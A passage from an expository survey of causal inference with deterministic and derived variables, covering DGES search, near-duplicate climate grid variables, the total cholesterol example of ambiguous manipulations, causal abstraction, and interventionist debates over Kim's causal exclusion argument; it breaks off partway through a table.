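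The usual score also needs a correction because it includes the logarithm of the residual variance. The score breaks down when this variance is zero, according to the *DGES* documentation for causal-learn, a software library that includes the method. Li and colleagues add a small constant to the variance.

The tests of DGES used random graphs with as many links as variables and with one or two deterministic sets of at least three variables each. The linear tests used 8 to 16 variables with 500 samples, and 8 variables with 100 to 2,000 samples. The nonlinear tests used 6 to 10 variables with 100 samples, and 6 variables with 50 to 250 samples. Each setting had ten runs, scored only on the links between deterministic variables and the rest. DGES and full exact search generally made fewer errors than ordinary greedy search, which did better than Glymour's procedure. The running time of DGES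 grew much more slowly than that of exact search. The paper plots the error rates but doesn't tabulate them, so the size of the advantage is hard to state.

The comparison with Glymour's procedure is also weak evidence. Li and colleagues implemented it by removing a variable from the conditioning set when its covariance with another exceeded 0.9. Checking variables in pairs is a poor way to detect that one is the sum of several others, because no single term determines the sum. In the coin example, each coin has a correlation of only about 0.71 with the number of heads.

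On the census data, DGES reconnected income to the rest of the graph by linking annual income to occupation, and adjusted income to sex and age. But for a set of only two variables, like the two incomes, the identifiability condition excludes any variable that either one directly causes. The data give no reason to link occupation to one version of income and age to the other.

### Neighbouring points on a climate grid

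Almost deterministic relations cause similar trouble. Ninad, Wahl and colleagues (2025), in *Causal discovery on vector-valued variables and consistency-guided aggregation*, discuss sea surface temperature, which climate scientists record at many points on a grid. Temperatures at neighbouring points can be nearly indistinguishable. Faithfulness may still hold, but detecting the remaining dependence takes far more data.

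Suppose the temperatures X and Y at neighbouring points have a correlation of 0.99. Air pressure Z somewhere else depends on Y alone, with a correlation of 0.5, and all three variables are normally distributed. Given X, the correlation between Y and Z falls to 0.08. With 500 independent samples, a standard test at the 5% level misses this correlation 56% of the time, and PC then deletes the true link between Y and Z. With 2,000 samples, the test misses it about 5% of the time. But if X and Y have a correlation of 0.999, the test misses the link 79% of the time even with 2,000 samples.

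Ninad and colleagues recommend treating the whole grid as one variable with many components. In their example, a variable depends on a two-component vector whose second component is an exact function of the first. If that function is one-to-one, PC finds no link between the vector and the other variable when run on the separate components. It does find one when run on the whole vector, because it then never conditions on one component while testing another.

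This approach requires the researcher to know in advance which components belong together, and it doesn't show which part of the ocean matters. Tests on long vectors are also unreliable when samples are small. The paper's main simulations, with 100 repetitions, do not include exact determinism. In those simulations, the search over separate components had the opposite fault. It found more links than the search over whole vectors, and a larger share of them were false.

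### Mechanism or definition

None of these methods can distinguish a deterministic causal mechanism from a definition. Exact search returns graphs of the same shape for the lawn with slippery steps and the coins with the noisy reading. Yet rain causes the ground to be wet, and a hose could wet it without rain, whereas the number of heads is defined by the coins and can't change unless a coin is turned over.

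A search that favours fewer links can select a variable computed from the causes instead of the causes themselves. Suppose two taps run independently into a tank at the same rate, and a gauge gives a noisy reading of the water level. The water enters through each tap separately, and the number of open taps is only a count. But drawing one arrow from the count to the gauge takes fewer links than drawing an arrow from each tap, so exact search selects the count as the cause.

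DGES shows the same limitation on real data. In the census data, it drew an arrow from adjusted income to annual income, although adjusted income is computed from annual income. Li and colleagues also ran DGES on 4,194 records from clinical drug trials, with 32 variables. It correctly detected that height, weight and BMI are deterministically related, but drew an arrow from weight to height and none from height to BMI. Li and colleagues say the method cannot identify the links inside a deterministic set without further assumptions.

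Researchers who know the relation in advance can build it into the search. Günther and colleagues combine time series from several river catchments and add a label for each catchment, which stands in for unmeasured differences between them. The label determines measured features such as altitude, so conditioning on it would lead the search to delete the link from altitude to river runoff. Their algorithm therefore tests the measured features without the label before adding it. They state that the label is not a causal variable.

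*Identifying Causal Effects Under Functional Dependencies* (Chen and Darwiche, 2024) shows that, when the causal graph is known, knowing that certain variables are functions of their parents makes it possible to calculate some causal effects from observational data that could not be calculated otherwise. But a residual variance of zero does not distinguish a causal mechanism, such as a wire between a switch and a lamp, from a definition, such as a formula in a spreadsheet. To tell them apart, a researcher has to intervene or learn how the variables were defined.

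## Total cholesterol and the effect of changing a sum

The noisy reading of the two coins depended only on how many showed heads, but for other sums it matters which part changes. Total cholesterol is the standard example. Low-density lipoprotein (LDL) cholesterol raises the risk of heart disease and high-density lipoprotein (HDL) cholesterol lowers it, but the original blood test measured only the two together. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (2017) describes trials in which researchers raised or lowered patients' total cholesterol through diet. Some researchers found that a higher total reduced heart disease, and others found the opposite.

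### Ambiguous manipulations

*Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations* (Spirtes and Scheines, 2004) uses this case to define a general problem, the ambiguous manipulation, which sets a variable without fixing the underlying variables that have the causal effects. "Set total cholesterol to 200" is ambiguous because many combinations of LDL and HDL add up to 200. The standard theory assumes that when somebody sets exactly one variable, how they do it makes no difference. Beckers and colleagues build the sum into their model as a constraint, but raising the total is still ambiguous until the modeller says which parts change.

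In the worked example, LDL and HDL each have two levels and vary independently. The total is low if both are low, high if both are high, and medium otherwise.

| HDL | LDL | Total | Share of people | Risk of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | low | 48% | 40% |
| high | low | medium | 12% | 10% |
| low | high | medium | 32% | 80% |
| high | high | high | 8% | 30% |

About 48% of the population has heart disease. A doctor who changes a patient's total cholesterol to medium can bring the risk to 80% if LDL is high afterwards, or to 10% if HDL is. Among people whose total is already medium, 61% have heart disease, because most of them have high LDL and low HDL.

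Spirtes and Scheines list four ways to answer what would happen if total cholesterol were set to medium. The first is to give the full range, 10% or 80%. The second is to put probabilities on the underlying combinations and average over them. The third is to say "can't tell". The fourth, which they call misleading, is to give one figure without mentioning the other.

A randomised trial gives this kind of misleading answer. If the trial drug works by raising HDL, the trial will find a risk of 10%, and its results won't show that another drug with the same effect on total cholesterol would have led to a risk of 80%. Randomisation removes the influence of hidden common causes, but it doesn't identify which component of total cholesterol the drug changed.

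### What a search can still conclude

Suppose a researcher has measured total cholesterol, heart disease, "disease 1" and "disease 2", but not LDL or HDL. High HDL raises the risk of disease 1 from 20% to 90%, and high LDL raises the risk of disease 2 from 30% to 80%. The researcher runs a search algorithm from the same family as PC that, unlike PC, allows for hidden common causes.

Diseases 1 and 2 are independent of each other, and each is correlated with the total. As with rain, the sprinkler and the wet ground, the algorithm classifies the total as a collider, and therefore as a cause of neither disease. This would be correct if every manipulation were unambiguous, but it is wrong for cholesterol, because a drug that raised the total by raising HDL would give most patients disease 1.

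Spirtes and Scheines keep the Markov condition, extended to graphs that contain definitions as well as causes. They drop the assumption that manipulations are unambiguous, and they interpret the algorithm's output more cautiously. To show what is lost, they compare the example above with a variant in which only the total matters for heart disease. In the variant, the risk is 10% for a low total, 30% for a medium one however it came about, and 80% for a high one. They call the total's effect on heart disease "determinate" here, because every way of setting the total to a given level produces the same risk.

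| Effect | LDL and HDL opposed, manipulations assumed unambiguous | LDL and HDL opposed, may be ambiguous | Only the total matters, assumed unambiguous | Only the total matters, may be ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disease 1 on disease 2, or the reverse | none | none | none | none |
| Disease 1 or 2 on the total or on heart disease | can't tell | can't tell | can't tell | can't tell |
| Total on disease 1 or 2 | none | can't tell | none | can't tell |
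| Total on heart disease | can't tell | can't tell | as observed | as observed |
| Heart disease on disease 1 or 2 | none | can't tell | none | none |
| Heart disease on the total | can't tell | can't tell | none | none |

"As observed" means that setting the total to a value gives the same risk as among people who already have that value. The algorithm can infer this when only the total matters, because heart disease is then independent of diseases 1 and 2 given the total. This extra independence shows that the arrow runs from the total to heart disease and no hidden common cause links them.

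When LDL and HDL are opposed, under the more cautious reading we also can no longer conclude that heart disease has no effect on diseases 1 and 2. This is presumably because heart disease has the same pattern of correlations as the total, so the data can't rule out that it is also a derived variable. A determinate effect on one variable doesn't guarantee determinate effects on others. Even when only the total matters for heart disease, setting the total to medium can lead to either a 20% or a 90% risk of disease 1.

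Faithfulness also has to change. In the variant, heart disease is independent of LDL and HDL given the total, but only because high LDL alone and high HDL alone happen to carry the same risk. The graph doesn't imply this independence, because it has arrows from both LDL and HDL to heart disease. Ordinary faithfulness would therefore rule out every case in which the total has a determinate effect on heart disease, so Spirtes and Scheines use a modified version that permits this kind of coincidence.

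They don't have a general method. If diseases 1 and 2 are correlated but become independent given some measured variable, no simple rule for reinterpreting the algorithm's output is both reliable and informative. In all such examples they examined, the data contained a warning sign that the algorithm could check for and then return "can't tell". They leave open whether such a sign always exists and whether a practical algorithm could do better.

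### The same system in other variables

Total cholesterol, like the number of heads, discards information. Spirtes's *Variable Definition and Causal Inference* shows that a change of variables can cause trouble even when it loses no information. Replacing height in inches with height in feet is harmless. Replacing height and weight with their sum and difference is odder, although the sum and difference together still determine both.

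Spirtes's main example is a pair of particles at rest on a line, at positions P and Q. Across many such pairs, the positions are independent and each has a variance of 1. He then describes the same pairs by C = 2P + Q and D = P + 2Q, which have a correlation of 0.8. Neither causes the other. They have no hidden common cause either, because P and Q describe the same facts as C and D rather than causing them. So the correct graph has no arrow between C and D, and the Markov condition wrongly implies that they are independent.

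Spirtes restores the Markov condition by joining C and D with a double-headed arrow, which researchers often use for a hidden common cause. However, this makes correlations less informative. In linear models with normal distributions, any correlation could come from the choice of variables, so a correlation alone no longer shows that two variables are causally connected in any way.

Redefining the variables can also make a simple graph complicated. If A causes B, and a researcher records 2A + B and A + 2B instead, then in equilibrium each new variable depends on the other, so the graph contains a cycle. When Spirtes wrote, no search algorithm had been proved reliable for graphs with both cycles and double-headed arrows.

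The choice of variables also determines what counts as changing only one thing. Moving the first particle alone changes both C and D. Raising C by 3 while holding D fixed requires moving the first particle forward by 2 and the second back by 1.

Spirtes grants that P and Q may be the right variables for particles because they describe separate places, but this reason doesn't apply to IQ and personality, or to GDP and inflation, which don't occupy separate places. We also can't assume that treatments act on the components that seem most natural to us. One drug might change LDL alone, while another might change total cholesterol and leave the difference between LDL and HDL unchanged.

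Ambiguity arises when a researcher combines variables and then drops some of them. Suppose a variable records only whether two coins match. If they don't match, turning over either coin will make them match. If the model also contains one of the coins, changing only the match variable means turning over the other coin. If the model contains only the match variable, there is no reason to choose one coin over the other.

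### One total and two risks

In *Neural Causal Abstractions*, Xia and Bareinboim (2024) simplify the cholesterol case by making LDL and HDL each 0 or 1, so the total is 0, 1 or 2. The probability of heart disease is 0.9 for people with LDL but no HDL and 0.1 for everybody else. A model whose only cholesterol variable is the total has to give a single probability of disease under do(total = 1), so it can't match both the 0.9 for LDL alone and the 0.1 for HDL alone.

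Suppose that a share w of the people moved to a total of 1 get there with LDL, and the rest with HDL. Their risk is then

0.9w + 0.1(1 − w) = 0.1 + 0.8w.

People with a total of 0 have a risk of 0.1, so moving them to a total of 1 raises their risk by 0.8w, which could be anything from 0 to 0.8. People with a total of 2 also have a risk of 0.1, so moving them down to 1 raises their risk by the same amount. "The effect of total cholesterol" therefore has no definite value until somebody specifies w, and we can't say whether raising or lowering the total is harmful.

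Observational data contain an implicit value of w. In this model, a poor diet sets both LDL and HDL to 1 and a good diet sets both to 0, except that each independently takes the opposite value 10% of the time. Half of the people with a total of 1 have an LDL of 1, so the observed risk at that total is 0.5, which is not the risk of either group.

The diet has no effect on the overall risk of heart disease. Under either diet, 9% of people have LDL but no HDL, and 17.2% get heart disease. Switching everybody from the good diet to the poor one would raise average total cholesterol from 0.2 to 1.8 without changing the number of cases. Xia and Bareinboim, however, introduce poor diet as a known cause of heart disease.

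In this model, LDL minus HDL works as a summary, although the total does not. The difference equals 1 only for people with LDL and no HDL, and the risk is 0.1 at both of its other values. Grouping combinations of LDL and HDL by their difference is harmless because those with the same difference have the same effect on disease. But choosing the difference over the sum requires knowing how LDL and HDL affect disease, which the researchers who measured only the total didn't know.

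### Which actions count as interventions

Specifying w means saying which real actions count as setting the total to 1. In *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025) argue that every causal model needs such a rule, which they call an interpretation. They also argue that under one natural rule, no experiment could prove a model wrong.

They illustrate the problem with a dialogue. Omar has data on two correlated variables, A and B, and Sofia is sure that A causes B. She predicts that setting B to 5 won't change the distribution of A. Omar does something that makes B equal to 5, but A is now always 1. Sofia replies that he must have intervened on A as well, and tells him to try again. Eventually he finds a way to set B to 5 without changing the distribution of A, and Sofia declares her prediction confirmed.

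But she would have rejected any other result as the product of a botched intervention. Somebody who believed that B causes A could use the same trick. In Omar's data, A averages 2.5 when B is 5, so this person would accept only actions after which A averaged 2.5.

Sofia's rule follows directly from the mathematical definition of an intervention. An action counts as an intervention on certain variables if it gives them the intended distribution, leaves every other variable's dependence on its parents unchanged, and creates no dependencies that the graph excludes. These conditions hold exactly when the results of the action match the model's prediction. Therefore, every model that fits the observational data passes every test, whichever way its arrows point.

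Jørgensen and colleagues then prove that this circularity is hard to avoid. They list four requirements that seem reasonable for any interpretation:

- If an action produces exactly the results that the model predicts for some intervention, it counts as that intervention.
- No action counts as two interventions for which the model makes different predictions.
- Whether an action counts as a given intervention doesn't depend on which other interventions are under consideration.
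- An action that creates dependencies the graph excludes doesn't count as an intervention.

For every action that changes the distribution of the variables, only Sofia's rule meets all four conditions on the list. Suppose an action counts as an intervention but its results differ from what that intervention predicts. The results must still be compatible with the graph, or the action wouldn't count as any intervention. Some other intervention in the model, if necessary one that replaces every mechanism, therefore predicts exactly these results. The action has to count as that intervention too, so it counts as two interventions with different predictions, which violates the conditions.

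A usable interpretation must therefore give up at least one requirement, and Jørgensen and colleagues use total cholesterol to show how this makes a model testable. LDL and HDL are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. A heart disease score equals 2 × LDL − HDL plus noise. A researcher who sees only the total and the score finds that the score rises by 1/2 for each unit of the total, and proposes the model total → score. This model predicts that raising the average total by 1 will raise the average score by 1/2. An action that raises LDL by 1 raises the total by 1 but raises the score by 2.

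Under Sofia's rule, the action counts as an intervention on both variables because it changes how the score depends on the total, so it doesn't refute the model. Jørgensen and colleagues instead consider a rule that accepts only interventions that cut a variable off from its causes. The score still depends on the total after the action, so under this rule the action counts as an intervention on the total alone, and the model's prediction is wrong.

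An experimenter can discover this error without knowing that the total has parts, but only by comparing the trial with a prediction from observational data. This goes a little further than Spirtes and Scheines, who point out that nothing in a trial reveals the ambiguity. However, an experimenter who suspected a hidden common cause would have another explanation for the mismatch.

The prediction of 1/2 is correct for an action that raises LDL and HDL by half a unit each, but raising HDL alone by 1 lowers the score by 1. Because this model is linear and normal, the example also counts against Spirtes's remark that ambiguity does not seem to arise in linear models with normal distributions.

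Another way to avoid the circle is to count only the simplest action that achieves a given setting, but this requires a standard of simplicity from outside the model. In one example, a figure can stand at any of six places, three on the left and three on the right. Two on the left give a reward and the third, the nearest, brings a loss. If the simplest way of going left is to pick one of the three at random, going left brings a reward two times in three, as the observational data suggest, but if the simplest way is the one with the fewest steps, going left always brings a loss.

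In practice, scientists usually avoid this circularity by describing the action in advance, for example as giving a certain pill to randomly chosen patients. Jørgensen and colleagues accept that protocols and background knowledge serve this purpose, and argue that a model can be proved wrong only relative to an agreement about what counts as an intervention. For total cholesterol, there was no obvious agreement, because a diet, a drug that acts on LDL and a drug that acts on HDL could all count as interventions on the total.

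### Derived variables in epidemiology

Epidemiologists call this a problem of treatment versions, and it can affect many of their variables. In *Depicting deterministic variables within directed acyclic graphs (DAGs)*, Berrie, Arnold and colleagues (2024) recommend drawing deterministic variables explicitly, covering both derived variables and compositional data, in which parts make up a whole. They propose that researchers first consider all the variables, including the deterministic variable and the parents that determine it, and then choose whether to study the deterministic variable or its parents.

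Body mass index (BMI) is weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres, so the full graph contains height → BMI ← weight. Someone who is 1.60 m tall and weighs 64 kg has a BMI of 25, as does someone who is 1.80 m tall and weighs 81 kg. Because adults' height won't change, a researcher who wants to know what would happen if they lowered their BMI can ask about weight instead. This removes one ambiguity but leaves another, because people can lose weight as fat, muscle or water, through exercise, surgery or illness.

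With parts and wholes, the choice of variables in a regression determines which change the result describes. The cholesterol score of Jørgensen and colleagues, 2 × LDL − HDL, shows how much this can matter. A regression of the score on different sets of variables gives these coefficients for the total:

| Variables in the regression | Coefficient of the total | How the total rises |
|---|---|---|
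| Total only | +1/2 | in the mix found in the population |
| Total and LDL | −1 | through HDL alone |
| Total and HDL | +2 | through LDL alone |

All three regressions are correct. A regression that includes LDL holds it fixed, so total cholesterol can rise only if HDL rises, which makes the total look protective. The other variable in the model determines which part of the sum changes, just as it determined which coin to turn over in the matching coins example.

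The coefficient of LDL changes in the same way. It is 2 if the regression also includes HDL, and 3 if it includes the total instead, because an extra unit of LDL then has to replace a unit of HDL. In a diet study where the total is daily calories, the same choice determines whether the coefficient measures the effect of adding fat to the diet or of eating fat in place of something else. Researchers often adjust for the total by default, and a graph that shows the total together with its parts makes it easier to notice that this changes which effect they are estimating.

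### When the mix is stable

An ambiguous effect can still be useful. If a drug always raises LDL and HDL in the same proportion, a trial of that drug gives the right prediction for future patients who take it, even if nobody knows that cholesterol comes in two kinds. *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models* (2021) measures the error that comes from replacing LDL and HDL with their total. The modeller must first state how each intervention on the total changes LDL and HDL, with probabilities if necessary. The error depends on which diets the modeller allows, and can be lower when these are restricted to diets with comparable effects on LDL and HDL than when any diet is allowed.

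*Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* (Xia and Bareinboim, 2025) defines the effect of an ambiguous intervention as an average over the ways of carrying it out, weighting each way by how often it occurs naturally, given the causes of the ambiguous variable. In the paper's example, two insurance companies each sell the same two cheap plans. Claims succeed 90% of the time under one plan and 10% under the other. The better plan makes up 80% of the cheap plans sold by the first company and 20% of those sold by the second. If w is the better plan's share, buying a cheap plan gives a success rate of 0.1 + 0.8w, which is 0.74 at the first company and 0.26 at the second.

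The average over both companies depends on each company's share of the customers. The paper's figure of 0.596 is correct if the shares are 70% and 30%. But in the model as stated, each company has half the customers, which would make the average 0.5.

This approach requires an extra arrow in the graph. With all the plans listed separately, the company affects a claim only through the plan, so the graph is company → plan → claim. If the plan variable records only whether the plan is cheap or expensive, the company still affects claims among people with cheap plans, so the graph also needs an arrow from company to claim. Xia and Bareinboim prove that their method always yields a coarse model that agrees with the detailed one on every question about the coarse variables, as long as an intervention such as "buy a cheap plan" has the meaning they give it.

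In a cholesterol model, the extra arrows would run from whatever affects the balance between LDL and HDL, including the treatment, to heart disease. Suppose a trial reaches its target total with a drug for which w is 0.2, and its patients have a risk of 0.26. If a hospital adopts the same target but uses a drug for which w is 0.8, its patients will have a risk of 0.74. A doctor therefore needs to know both the target and the drug to predict the risk, and the prediction holds only if the drug shifts LDL and HDL in the same proportions as it did in the trial.

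## Mental states and the brain states they depend on

Mental states raise the question of whether a variable that depends on lower-level variables can cause anything. Suppose Anna decides to raise her arm, and the arm goes up. Let M represent whether she makes the decision, P her brain state at that moment, and E whether the arm rises. Her decision supervenes on her brain state, so she could not have decided differently without some difference in her brain. But if her brain state is enough to make the arm rise, her decision seems to contribute nothing further to causing it.

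### Kim's exclusion argument

The philosopher Jaegwon Kim turned this worry into an argument against non-reductive physicalism, the view that mental states depend entirely on physical states but are not identical to them. Non-reductive physicalists usually deny identity because different brain states can amount to the same decision, as different arrangements of molecules can give a gas the same temperature. The argument has four premises:

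1. M supervenes on P but is not identical to it.
2. P is a sufficient cause of E. This rests on causal completeness, the principle that every physical event with a cause has a sufficient physical cause.
3. No event has more than one sufficient cause, except in cases of overdetermination, as when two bullets strike a victim at once and either alone would have killed.
4. Ordinary actions are not cases of overdetermination.

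It follows that M does not cause E. Stern and Eva (2020) explain in *Antireductionist Interventionism* that the same reasoning applies if the effect is a later mental state. P causes a later brain state, and that brain state determines the later mental state, so M again contributes nothing. Anyone who accepts premises 2 to 4 must either identify M with P or accept epiphenomenalism, the view that mental states have no effects.

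*Kim on Causal Exclusion* objects to premise 3 because Kim never defines overdetermination precisely and relies on an equally undefined idea of a complete, independent cause. The two bullets are independent because either could have missed while the other hit, but M and P are not independent in this sense because P determines M.

### Baumgartner's argument from Woodward's definition

Lawrence Shapiro and Elliott Sober hoped to replace this metaphysical dispute with an experiment in which we change M while holding fixed any common causes of M and E. If E changes too, that is evidence that M causes E. They relied on Woodward's 2003 account of causes as things we can intervene on. But Baumgartner explains in *Rendering Interventionism and Non-Reductive Physicalism Compatible* (2013) why that account, taken literally, implies that M causes nothing.

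Woodward's 2003 definition of a direct cause is the usual test for drawing an arrow from X to Y. X is a direct cause of Y if some possible intervention on X changes Y, or its probabilities, while every other variable in the chosen set stays fixed. Woodward also requires the intervention to be independent of any cause of Y that acts by a route bypassing X, and this requirement is the important one here.

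Baumgartner applies this definition to Anna's decision as follows:

- P causes E by a route that bypasses M, because P determines M without causing it.
- An intervention on M with respect to E must therefore be independent of P.
- M cannot change unless P changes, so no such intervention is possible.
- A cause has to be something we can intervene on, so M does not cause E.

This argument has no premise about overdetermination, so Baumgartner claims in *Interventionist Causal Exclusion and Non-reductive Physicalism* (2009) that it needs weaker premises than the classical exclusion arguments.

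Leaving P out of the model doesn't help, because an intervention on M has to be independent of every rival cause of E, including those the modeller has left out. Woodward defines causes relative to a chosen set of variables, but he doesn't define interventions that way.

Baumgartner shows that relaxing this requirement, so that only causes inside the chosen set count, would make ordinary correlations look causal. Suppose hot weather leads a kiosk to cut its ice cream prices, which raises sales. The heat also brings more swimmers to the lake, and some of them drown. In a model that contains only prices, sales and drownings, the price cut would pass as an intervention on sales. Since price cuts and drownings tend to happen on the same days, ice cream sales would count as a cause of drowning.

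### Woodward's revised definitions

In *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion* (2011; final version 2015), Woodward replies that exclusion arguments involve mistaken assumptions about what to hold fixed. He reserves ordinary causal graphs for sets of variables that satisfy independent fixability. M, P and E don't satisfy it, because P can't stay in one state while M takes every possible value. The 2003 definitions therefore don't apply to this set, and Baumgartner can't use them to show that M has no causal effect.

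But this alone wouldn't show that M causes E either. Woodward makes two exceptions for sets that include a variable and its supervenience base. An intervention on M may also change P and affect E through P. When we test whether M causes E, we still hold fixed the ordinary alternative causes of E, but not the supervenience base of M or of E. Baumgartner spells out the resulting definition of a cause, which Woodward only sketches. Under this definition, M causes E if changing Anna's decision, along with her brain state, changes whether her arm rises.

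Woodward supports the exceptions with examples in which nobody would require the related variables to be held fixed. It would be absurd to try to find the effect of total cholesterol on heart disease by varying the total while holding LDL and HDL fixed. A researcher testing a drug can't change which drug the patients take while holding its chemical composition fixed, but nobody concludes from this that drugs don't cure diseases. Stephen Yablo gives a similar example, in which a pigeon that pecks at anything red pecks at a scarlet card. We can't remove the card's redness while keeping it scarlet, but its redness still seems to be what makes the pigeon peck.

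Baumgartner doubts that these examples carry over to minds. Total cholesterol is just LDL plus HDL, and being red is just being one of the particular shades of red. The drug researcher likewise assumes a single process from the pill to recovery, which she can describe in more or less chemical detail. In each case there's only one causal route, so the finer description can't distort a test of the coarser one. But non-reductive physicalists deny that a decision is just a brain state, and some of them think it has causal powers of its own. If M and P were two distinct properties without a supervenience relation, we would insist on holding P fixed while testing M. According to Baumgartner, non-reductive physicalists therefore need a further principle, that a variable's supervenience base can never distort a test of that variable's effects, even when the two are distinct properties. He argues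 that nobody has shown this principle to be true, though he doesn't claim that it's false.

I find no difficulty

 in raising my arm when I decide to, Anna might object, and any experiment would bear her out. But an epiphenomenalist expects the same results, because her brain state changes whenever her decision does.

### Two graphs that no experiment can separate

One graph has arrows to E from both P and M, and another has an arrow to E only from P. Their predictions differ for only one experiment, changing M while holding P fixed, and that experiment is impossible. Baumgartner concludes that no evidence from interventions can distinguish a mental state that is a cause from one that has no effects. Yet under the revised definition, the graph with the arrow from M is always the correct one, because M counts as a cause of E whenever changing M goes with a change in E, even if all the influence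 comes from P.

According to Baumgartner, Woodward thinks it is a mistake to ask which graph is true. For an interventionist, causal structures differ only if they differ in what we can change by changing something else. The graphs do not differ in this way, so they represent the same causal structure.

Baumgartner answers that the arrow from M is then only a drawing convention. We could equally choose to draw as few arrows as possible, which would leave M without effects. If we instead read the revised definition as a claim about the world, it assumes from the start that there are no mental states without effects, and an epiphenomenalist has no reason to accept it. This is a serious problem for Shapiro and Sober, who wanted experimental evidence against epiphenomenalism. It is less of a problem for Woodward, who, as Baumgartner notes, never claimed that experiments could settle the exclusion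 problem.

The revised definition also gives M less independence than some non-reductive physicalists want. Suppose P sends a signal to the motor cortex, which then moves the arm. If we hold the signal fixed, changing Anna's decision no longer affects her arm. M is therefore a direct cause of the signal only, and it affects everything later through the same physical chain as P does.

### Supervenience as an arrow

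In *Causal Exclusion and Causal Bayes Nets*, Gebharter (2017) reaches an epiphenomenalist conclusion from the general rules for causal graphs. He argues that supervenience formally behaves like causation. Stern and Eva illustrate the similarity with a surface whose subatomic structure fixes both its colour and its electrical conductivity. Once we know the structure, learning the colour gives us no further information about the conductivity, as if the two were effects of a common cause. Gebharter therefore represents supervenience by an arrow from the base to the variable that depends on it, and applies the Markov condition to the whole graph. He also assumes causal minimality, which forbids any arrow that we could delete without violating the Markov condition.

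Stern and Eva reconstruct the exclusion argument with brain states P₁ and P₂ at two times, and the mental states M₁ and M₂ that depend on them. Its assumptions give the graph M₁ ← P₁ → P₂ → M₂, in which the outer arrows stand for supervenience and the middle one for causation. The Markov condition requires M₁ to be independent of P₂ and M₂ given P₁. This holds automatically, because P₁ determines M₁, and a variable with only one possible value can't be correlated with anything. By the same reasoning, M₂ is independent of P₁ and M₁ given P₂. The graph therefore satisfies the Markov condition without any arrow from M₁. Adding one to P₂ or M₂ would violate minimality, so M₁ has no effects.

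Gebharter's *Causal exclusion without physical completeness and no overdetermination* (also 2017) shows that this version, unlike Kim's, requires neither causal completeness nor a ban on overdetermination. P₁ only has to influence P₂, and the influence can be probabilistic.

*Causal Stance*, a preprint by Ohmura and Kuniyoshi (2026), argues that Kim confuses causal completeness with physical determinism. Laws such as force = mass × acceleration relate quantities without marking one as the cause. So even if physical states determine later physical states, it doesn't follow that all causes are physical. If this objection is right, Kim's second premise needs a separate defence, but Gebharter's argument doesn't use that premise.

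Minimality is easier to question. Stern and Eva cite a 2011 theorem that derives it from the Markov condition and the interventionist idea of a direct cause. The theorem assumes that every combination of values has positive probability. Supervenience violates this assumption because it makes some combinations of values of M and P impossible, so the usual justification for minimality isn't available where Gebharter needs it. Stern and Eva still accept minimality here, as a plausible extension of the ordinary condition.

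### A brain state with three values

An example shows what we can and can't infer from the probabilities. Suppose P has three equally common values, states 1, 2 and 3. Anna decides to raise her arm in states 1 and 2, so M is 1, but not in state 3, so M is 0. The table gives the chance that her arm rises under three assumptions about states 1 and 2.

| P | M | States 1 and 2 alike | States 1 and 2 slightly different | States 1 and 2 opposed |
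|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 90% | 95% | 90% |
| 2 | 1 | 90% | 85% | 10% |
| 3 | 0 | 10% | 10% | 50% |

If states 1 and 2 are alike with respect to E, M and P each make the other irrelevant to E. Once we know that Anna has decided to raise her arm, knowing which of the two brain states she is in doesn't help us predict E. Her brain state also determines her decision, so if we know the state, learning the decision adds nothing. Yet E depends on both variables, so this is another exception to the intersection axiom, as the dial, lamp and light sensor were. No causal graph of these variables is therefore a perfect map.

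With supervenience drawn as an arrow from P to M, two graphs satisfy both the Markov condition and minimality:

- M ← P → E, in which the decision is idle
- P → M → E, in which the brain state affects the arm only through the decision

Minimality therefore doesn't rule out mental causation in this case. Gebharter's conclusion follows only if we also assume a direct arrow from P to E. A physicalist has a reason to assume one, since otherwise no purely physical route would lead from the brain to the arm, but that reason comes from physicalism rather than from the probabilities.

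If states 1 and 2 give slightly different chances of movement, P still makes M irrelevant to E, but M no longer makes P irrelevant. Even if we know that Anna has decided to raise her arm, we can still learn from her brain state whether the chance of movement is 95% or 85%. The graph now needs an arrow from P to E, and minimality then rules out one from M to E, leaving only M ← P → E. Someone who measures only M and E can't detect the change, because the chance of movement after a decision is still 90% on average.

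Gebharter's reasoning treats M as redundant in both cases, given the arrow from P to E, because P already contains all the information M could give about E. Others think the first case favours M. According to Stern and Eva, the philosophers Christian List and Peter Menzies hold that a higher-level cause takes precedence over a lower-level one when the effect is insensitive to how the higher-level cause comes about. An experimenter could confirm this insensitivity by moving Anna from state 1 to state 2 and seeing no change in her arm. What matters is whether she decides, and M represents this.

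Woodward's revised definition makes M a cause in both cases, because changing M from 0 to 1 always raises the chance of movement. Read literally, it also makes M a cause when states 1 and 2 have opposite effects. The chance of movement is then 50% on average whether or not Anna decides to raise her arm, but an intervention that takes her from state 3 to state 1 raises it to 90%, and one that has the same effect on M but takes her to state 2 lowers it to 10%. As in the cholesterol problem, M counts as a cause because some way of changing it changes E, but we can't predict from the value of M alone which way E will change.

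### When the base can be left out

Several replies to Gebharter dispute his choice of variables. In *In defense of interventionist solutions to exclusion*, Polger, Shapiro and Stern (2018) argue that M and P should not compete, because a model that assumes the ordinary Markov condition should not contain both. In a later paper, Stern and Eva allow both in the same model but deny that a missing arrow there proves that M is idle.

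Stern and Eva support this with an example about the contraceptive pill. Suppose the pill adds 2 cases of thrombosis per 10,000 women and pregnancy adds 10, and that the pill lowers the chance of pregnancy from 20% to zero. The pill then causes 2 extra cases directly and prevents 2 by preventing pregnancies. In a model with only the pill and thrombosis, the two variables are independent, so minimality leaves no arrow between them. Adding pregnancy to the model restores the arrow. Stern and Eva conclude that X can be a cause of Y if an arrow or chain of arrows leads from X to Y in the graph for at least one suitable set of variables. M meets this condition for E because an arrow leads from M to E when the model contains only those two variables.

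The comparison is imperfect, however, because adding pregnancy to the model reveals an effect of the pill, whereas adding P removes the apparent effect of M. When adding a variable makes an arrow disappear, we often conclude that the arrow was spurious. For example, daily sales of ice cream and suntan lotion are correlated, but the arrow between them disappears once the model includes the weather.

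Stern and Eva answer that the weather is a common cause of both kinds of sales, but P does not cause M, so it is not a common cause of M and E. The usual rule forbids omitting common causes, so it permits omitting P. A defender of Kim can propose a stricter rule, which also forbids omitting a supervenience base that influences the other variables. Stern and Eva describe a compromise that lets the modeller omit the base if M makes it irrelevant to everything else in the model.

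| What the modeller must include | States 1 and 2 alike | States 1 and 2 slightly different |
|---|---|---|
| Common causes only | M can cause E | M can cause E |
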